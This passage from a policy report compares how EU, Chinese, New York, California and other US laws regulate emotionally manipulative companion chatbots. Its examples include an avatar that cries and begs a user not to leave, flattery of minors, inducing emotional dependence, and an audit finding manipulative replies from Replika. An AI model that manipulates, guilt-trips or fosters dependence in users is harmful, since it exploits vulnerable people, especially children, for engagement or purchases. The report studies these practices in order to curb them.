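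*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains the relevant part, Article 14. Companies whose chatbots are accessible to minors would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would have to assess this risk before launch and keep monitoring it, although the smallest companies would be exempt from monitoring. A chatbot inside a game or social network would not be allowed to switch itself on or encourage children to use it.

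The same duties would apply to companion apps and general-purpose chatbots, which is sensible given how children use them. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French children and teenagers, in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it.

Under Article 14, regulators would not have to prove significant harm. But the article targets something closer to emotional overreliance than to manipulation, so it might not cover a chatbot that pressures a child into a single purchase. Roeingh also notes that the article does not expressly mention training, where much of a chatbot's agreeable behaviour originates and where Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to manipulate.

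The KIDS Act is still a proposal and would protect only minors. Other EU rules may fill part of the gap. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, points out that the Digital Services Act already gives online platforms a general duty to keep minors safe, and that a planned Digital Fairness Act should address many of the same design practices. Goutbeek (2026), in a paper for the European Policy Centre, calls existing regulation of AI companions insufficient and makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act.

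### China's rules on dependence and departure

China has gone further than the EU by adopting rules specifically for emotional chatbots. The government published a draft on 27 December 2025, took comments until 25 January 2026 and issued the final Interim Measures on 10 April. They have been in force since 15 July.

The draft in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) covered services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The final version is narrower because it requires the emotional interaction to be ongoing. It excludes customer service, work assistants, educational tools and similar services unless they involve such interaction. A general-purpose chatbot that regularly comforts its users might still be covered, but the boundary is not obvious.

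The Measures expressly include care and companionship delivered through text, images, voice and video, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A comforting sticker or a sad voice can therefore count as part of the service. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) notes that the government has published a separate draft on digital virtual humans, which could add rules for avatars.

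Several of the duties concern dependence and manipulation:

- A company may not excessively please users in order to induce dependence or addiction and so damage their real relationships.
- It may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests.
- It may not make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a goal of its service.
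- When a user asks to leave, the company must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct her by continuing the interaction.

The rule about goals could apply to the reward used in training, which most other laws don't regulate. But a regulator would need to inspect the reward, and a company that gave comfort more weight than extra time could deny that dependence was a goal. Compliance with the rule about leaving is much easier to check from outside the company.

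The company must also remind every user of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If someone seems to be growing dependent, it must show a prominent notice that the replies come from AI. It may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and it needs a guardian's consent to provide other emotional services to children under 14. It must also assess the safety of any synthetic training data. That would apply to a commercial chatbot trained, like PEGS, on conversations generated by another model.

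The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts them at usually about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations or a refusal to correct violations, and up to about $30,000 if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The authorities' power to suspend a service is a much greater threat to a large company. App stores must also check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment, and can refuse to list it.

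### New York and California

New York's S9051B addresses simulated feelings most directly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars companies from providing twelve types of feature to minors.

Eight of them concern the relationship between chatbot and user. The chatbot may not suggest that it is human or alive, or that it has human emotions or a personal or professional relationship with the user. It may not express personal opinions, make emotional appeals, flatter the user or bring up her emotions without being asked. It may not use health or other personal details that she revealed in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. The law also prohibits deceiving minors about whether the chatbot is a machine, and the state's attorney general can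 add to the list other features that simulate companionship.

The other four cover encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; trying to maximise engagement in ways that override safety guardrails; and sexual content.

The law applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in natural language, except tools that can discuss only a narrow subject, such as a company's products. Its definition of generative AI includes images, audio and video, so an avatar's generated tears should count as output. A sticker that a program picks from a fixed collection is less certain to count, because the program doesn't generate it.

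Adults can still use these features, but only after an age check. A company may not take a user's word that she is over 18, so it must give the restricted version to anyone whose age it has not checked. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, concentrates on disclosure and safety. Its main duties include detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help, blocking sexual content for minors, reminding them that they are talking to AI, and suggesting breaks (Rogers, 2026). Injured people can sue under SB 243, but only the attorney general can enforce New York's earlier companion law from 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). S9051B does not give individuals a right to sue either.

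California has since passed another chatbot law, SB 1119. It generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour and adds risk assessments and independent audits, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026).

### What the twelve state laws have in common

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared them before New York adopted S9051B, so its count uses New York's 2025 law. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

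All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Ten give minors extra protection, which generally includes reasonable measures against emotional manipulation, dependence and features that maximise engagement. Several also prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

Most of the laws apply only to chatbots that seem human and maintain a relationship over several conversations. Five laws, including Colorado's and Connecticut's, cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation through text, audio or video. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) supports the broader approach, concluding that policymakers have no meaningful reason to separate companion apps from other chatbots that people use for companionship.

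### A crying avatar at goodbye

Suppose a user tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and its avatar bursts into tears and begs her to stay. She talks for another minute and then leaves without buying anything. The table shows how each law would probably apply.

| Law | If she is an adult | If she is a child | What someone would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, though her age may count as a vulnerability | A distorted decision and significant harm |
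| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Not covered | Possibly prohibited | The design is likely to create emotional dependence |
| China's Interim Measures | Prohibited if it obstructs her exit | The same, and the avatar may not be a virtual partner or relative | She asked to leave and the service continued |
| New York's S9051B (from January 2027) | Allowed after an age check | Prohibited | The avatar suggested human emotions or made an emotional appeal, and no valid check had shown that she was an adult |
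| California's SB 243 | The tears are not prohibited | The tears are not prohibited, but reminders and breaks apply | A required notice or safeguard was missing |
| Most other state laws | Mainly disclosure | Often covered | Usually, that the company had reason to know she was a minor and did not take reasonable measures |

Under the AI Act, an experiment like De Freitas and colleagues' could show that an avatar's tears changed users' decisions. But a delay of a minute or so falls far short of significant harm. A stronger case would need a user who had lost sleep for months or become seriously distressed, and evidence that the avatar caused this.

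China's rule avoids this problem because nobody has to prove harm or intent. Disputes would be about what counts as asking to leave. The Measures mention on-screen controls, voice commands and keywords, so pressing an exit button clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether saying "I should probably get some sleep" does. A company might also argue that a brief look of sadness as the window closes does not obstruct anyone.

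The case fits New York's law unusually well. Brinsa describes a memo from the bill's sponsor about chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, to make the users feel guilty and keep them talking. If the user were a child, the tears would violate the law even if she left immediately. An adult would have the same protection until the company verified that she was an adult.

A more effective tactic would be for the avatar to smile and say that it had "one more thing" to mention. New York's law might not cover this, because a hint is not clearly an emotional appeal or a claim to have feelings. The ban on maximising engagement would help only if the chatbot had overridden a safety guardrail. China's rule could still apply, because the chatbot would be continuing the interaction after the user asked to leave.

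Adults in the EU and the US have little protection in either version. They could use consumer law instead, as the groups that filed the FTC complaint against Replika did, but that is easier when the chatbot is selling something.

### Does disclosure help people who already know?

The duty that all twelve state laws share may do the least to address manipulation. In interviews, Cao and colleagues found that people confide in chatbots even when they doubt that AI can care about them.

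Disclosure still has some value. It takes little effort, and some users believe that AI cares about them. A child may need the reminder more than an adult.

A more specific notice, such as AI Watchdog's warnings about manipulative tactics, might work better, but none of the laws clearly requires one. China's notice to users who seem dependent comes closest because their behaviour triggers it, but it only repeats that the replies come from AI.

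### Can a company predict dependence?

The KIDS Act would require companies to judge before launch whether a design is likely to create emotional dependence. Roeingh doubts that anyone can make this judgment clearly. A child may return to a chatbot every day and find comfort in it without being harmed, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. He places a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves in the grey area where regular use starts to become reliance.

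Detectors raise too many false alarms to be conclusive. Monitoring after launch would help, but some children might already have become dependent by then.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this difficulty by regulating what the chatbot does. Without measuring anyone's attachment, a tester can check whether the chatbot stops when asked or claims to have feelings. New York's law works this way, but it also prohibits some harmless replies. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that". The reply could be encouragement or illegal flattery.

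New York's definition covers a feature that produces such output "at any point", so a single slip might be a violation. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day to New Yorkers whose age nobody has checked, and it slips once in every 10,000 replies. If a court counted each of those 100 daily slips as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. The "reasonable measures" standard in California's SB 1119 is more lenient toward a company that tries hard and sometimes fails, but it also makes it easier for a careless company to defend itself.

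Chinese scholars have found similar problems with the Interim Measures. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) call for clearer definitions and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They also criticise how the Measures identify vulnerable people and want the rules to consider a user's mental state. That could protect a depressed adult whom an age limit would miss, but the company would first have to learn that she is depressed.

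### The price of checking everyone's age

Rules that protect only minors also affect adults, because companies must find out which users are minors. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, objects that bans would force companies to adopt problematic age verification. People who tell a chatbot about their health or relationships have especially good reason not to want their identity attached to the account.

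To limit this risk, New York's law requires companies to offer more than one way to check age. At least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. Companies must generally delete the information as soon as the check is over, and may not use it for anything else.

Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* describes the European Commission's app, which can prove that someone is old enough without revealing anything else about them. But an EU official said that chatbots could also estimate age from behaviour or bank card information. Using behaviour might mean analysing the conversations that the law is supposed to protect.

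The age limit is also disputed. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, criticised the original New York bill for treating a 16-year-old doing research like a 7-year-old playing games, and wanted the law to cover only children under 13. But teenagers also form attachments to chatbots, so different rules for different ages might work better. China already does this to some extent by requiring a guardian's consent only for children under 14.

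### Could the rules take away useful support?

The hardest choice is whether to let a companion chatbot use what a child has told it before. It can use a record of her loneliness to draw her back, but the same record can help it detect that she is getting worse. The KIDS Act would let a chatbot use earlier conversations when safety requires it, for example if a child had mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before.

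New York's restriction on memory has no such exception. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law might prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn her. A safety exception would allow the warning while still prohibiting the chatbot from using what a child confided the day before to sell her something.

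The restriction on emotional questions also has a drawback. If the student were 16, a chatbot could answer her message about feeling awful, but it might not be able to ask the next day how she was coping. Adults in the PAIR study valued follow-up questions, and some teenagers may too.

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, warns that the New York law could also restrict tutoring and homework tools. A maths tutor does not need to claim human feelings, so much of the tool could remain. But a tutor that can discuss other subjects does not qualify for the exception for narrow tools, so its developers would have to watch for praise that counts as flattery.

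ITIF prefers better parental controls to bans. Such controls can suit an individual child, but they depend on parents knowing what their children do. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while the figure based on parents' answers was 26%. Parental controls also don't protect lonely adults.

### Is there evidence that the laws work?

No published study seems to have measured whether any of these laws has reduced emotional manipulation, and most are too new for that. China's Measures have been in force for less than five months, New York's S9051B has not yet taken effect, and the KIDS Act may change before it becomes law. Italy's regulator punished a companion company, but the age check the company introduced in response to an order still did not work properly.

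China requires a safety assessment when a company launches an emotional chatbot and again when the chatbot reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The subjects listed for assessment include training data, the time people spend using the service, protection of minors, and the handling of crises and complaints. They do not specifically include how the chatbot responds when someone says goodbye, so a company could cover every listed subject without testing this.

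Researchers could test whether laws reduce manipulation by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit in places with different laws. If Replika's manipulative replies fell from the original 62 out of 200 to 40 out of 200 after a law took effect, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance alone. But a new model or a change in company policy could also cause it, so the researchers would need to test the same app over the same period somewhere without such a law.
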